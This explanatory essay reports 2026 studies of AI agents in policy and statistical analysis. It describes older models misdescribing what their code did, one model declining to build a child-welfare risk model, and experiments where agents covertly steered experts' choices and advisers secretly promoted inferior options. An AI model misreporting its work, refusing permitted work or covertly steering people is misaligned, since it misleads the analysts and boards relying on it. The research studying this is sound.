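When requests included no guidance, the newer models often explained why the recorded outcomes were misleading but still wrote code that trained on them. They did this in 57 per cent of responses on child welfare, 40 per cent on health care and 14 per cent on employment.

Of the 86 child-welfare responses with this mismatch, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. A careful analyst could read the warning and ask for a different model, but it does not help if the analyst runs the code without reading the explanation, or if another program runs it automatically. The other 23 responses are more worrying because they discuss the problem without this warning, so a reader may assume that the code deals with it.

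Some of the older models' responses made false claims. In one, the code trained a model on every child-welfare case, but the response said it would rank cases by their risk "if a case were not screened in". When given the three versions of the request that described the setting in ordinary language, the older models misled in this way or misdescribed their code in 8 per cent of responses, compared with 4 per cent without guidance. Perhaps these models repeated the stated goal without changing the method. Only 2 of the newer models' 1,350 responses to the same requests were misleading.

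Correct code can also hide an assumption. When Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all did so. But only 21 per cent of the newer models' responses, and 2 per cent of the older models', named any condition that makes this method valid. An analyst who did not already know about the frightened callers would have had no reason to ask about them.

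GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the older models, declined 43 times to build the child-welfare model because of concerns about ranking individual children and families, and offered summary statistics instead. Zhang and Coston excluded these refusals from the success rates because there was no prediction method to assess. But objecting to the task is also a judgement about how the problem is formulated, similar to the one Amsterdam's Participation Council made about Smart Check. None of the newer models objected strongly enough to decline.

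Another language model graded the responses. It agreed with a human check in 104 of 105 cases on whether the newer models' code aimed at the right target, so the main results are probably sound. The experiment did not include the follow-up questions an analyst might ask, and Zhang and Coston did not run the code. They also examined only one kind of mistake, and a model that handles past decisions correctly can still predict the wrong outcome.

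### An agent with a coin-flip opinion

People who work with agents usually assume that they keep the important decisions for themselves, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The company's usage data seem to support this assumption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and attributed to users about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do. But software made these attributions from transcripts, which might not show whose choice it was if a user accepted it because the agent had recommended it.

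Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes. They asked these analysts to estimate the effect of a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommend either offering it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

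Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced on the way:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences in levels between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
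| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

The first of these is an ordinary problem of operationalisation. Suppose a farm harvests 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000, and after the advice it harvests 5.4 tonnes at a cost of $1,100. Yield per hectare has risen by 8 per cent, well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar has fallen by about 2 per cent. A cooperative short of land might prefer to measure yield per hectare, while one whose members are in debt might prefer yield per dollar.

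For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from the analysts told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Zhang and Coston report that the figure was 92 per cent for the choice of outcome. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, 60 per cent of analysts who already favoured an option switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

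The direct effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an increase of about 35 points.

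The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. The options assigned by coin flip for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This makes sense if most analysts compared their estimate with the board's threshold, since whoever picks the measure would then largely determine the recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and the sample small, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure.

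### What the analysts said, and how well they worked

After the task, analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned its position, and that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the others.

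The 15 per cent figure does not prove that the rest were unaware of the agent's influence, since someone justifying the use of yield per hectare will normally give a reason for it rather than name the colleague who suggested it. But a board reading these justifications would have had little chance of discovering that the analysts had adopted positions chosen at random.

The agent also made the analyses more reliable. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Unless the two groups of analysts differed greatly in skill, the agent prevented far more outright errors than it is likely to have caused. A cooperative would be foolish to reject such help to protect its analysts' independence,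 because a freely chosen measure is useless if it is calculated wrongly.

### Why did they follow it?

One explanation is that the agent's reasons were good and persuaded the analysts. The high rate of switching supports this. So does the analysts' reuse of the agent's arguments, although people can also borrow an argument later to defend a choice they barely thought about.

Convenience would explain other results better. On 39 per cent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77 per cent, the agent had stated its preference before they took a side, and agreeing with it let them continue with the task. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe a similar pattern among 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task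 but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could check the agent's work. In the farm trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Expertise helps people to recognise invalid work, but both options in the farm trial were valid, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

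The most charitable reading is that the analysts sensibly deferred. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and the researchers had chosen the two options so that no one could call either a mistake. If a well-informed colleague prefers one of two good options, there is often no reason to spend half an hour on the other.

Deferring to the agent like this is reasonable when choosing a weighting scheme that barely affects the estimate. It is harder to defend when choosing the outcome measure, because that choice can turn an 8 per cent gain into a 2 per cent loss. The board could also have had a view about whether land or money mattered more, and an analyst who simply went along with the agent never asked the board.

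People also follow AI advisers towards clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some of the advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards such options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, yet most participants called them helpful. Although the participants were not experts and the advisers were not instructed to be honest, the result makes it unsafe to assume that people defer to AI only when doing so is harmless.

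The farm trial can't separate the three explanations, and different analysts may have had different reasons. A version in which some agents stated a preference without arguing for it would help. If analysts followed those agents just as often, persuasion would explain little.

The trial has other limits. It used one task and synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. The agent was also instructed to take a side, so an ordinary agent might push particular options less. Even without an assigned preference, though, the agent favoured certain options, choosing the same five in 91 per cent of runs.

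### If every agency uses the same model

That consistency matters more as more agencies use the same model. Suppose 20 agencies evaluate similar farm programmes. If half of them measured yield per hectare and half measured yield per dollar, readers would see from the conflicting results that the answer depends on the measure. If all 20 used an agent with the same preference and followed it as often as the analysts in the trial did, about 17 would choose the same measure, and readers might take their agreement for independent confirmation.

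The effect is larger with four decisions. If each agency had an 86 per cent chance of following the agent on each decision, about 55 per cent of agencies would follow it on all four. If agencies chose at random, only about 6 per cent would make those same four choices. The narrowing already seen in models' proposals for solving poverty could therefore extend to how agencies judge whether those proposals worked.

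Uniformity also has advantages. It makes results easier to compare, which is one reason for having an international poverty line. AI may also reduce the influence of analysts' politics. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared AI agents with 71 human teams that had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human teams' estimates varied with their attitudes to immigration, but the agents' estimates hardly changed when they received a prompt stating an anti-immigration belief.

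But analyses run with the same model can reach different conclusions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models on three research questions. Although they fixed in advance which quantity to estimate, the analyses reached conflicting conclusions, even among those that passed an automated quality check. Models strongly encouraged to find support for a hypothesis did so 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than models told it was implausible.

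The two findings may reflect different requests, since stating a belief puts less pressure on a model than asking for results that confirm it. Together they suggest two risks for public agencies. Agencies that accept a model's defaults may all make the same unexamined choice, while an agency that wants its programme to succeed can keep asking until it gets a favourable analysis. An auditor who saw only the final report might miss either problem.

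### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tested

Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts tell the model what to predict, in words and in mathematical notation, and how past decisions affected the outcomes. They also recommend specifying which records to use for training and which assumptions this requires. Their experiment supports much of this advice, because models given full guidance wrote suitable code 99 to 100 per cent of the time. They also propose a checklist for reviewing the code, including which columns and records it uses, instead of trusting the model's explanation. Nobody has tested whether these guidelines improve the work of real agencies.

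Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. They also want decision points to be visible during the work, and suggest that organisations decide in advance which choices need independent judgement and set aside time for them. The trial tested only agents that argued for one side, so it provides no evidence that these changes would work. Analysts in a hurry might read the arguments and then ask the agent which option it prefers.

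Turner suggests giving an agent standing instructions to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might disagree. He also wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis. This takes much less work with agents than it used to. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent could run them all and report how many meet the board's threshold. If the results depended mainly on whether they counted hectares or dollars, the analyst could take that question to the board.
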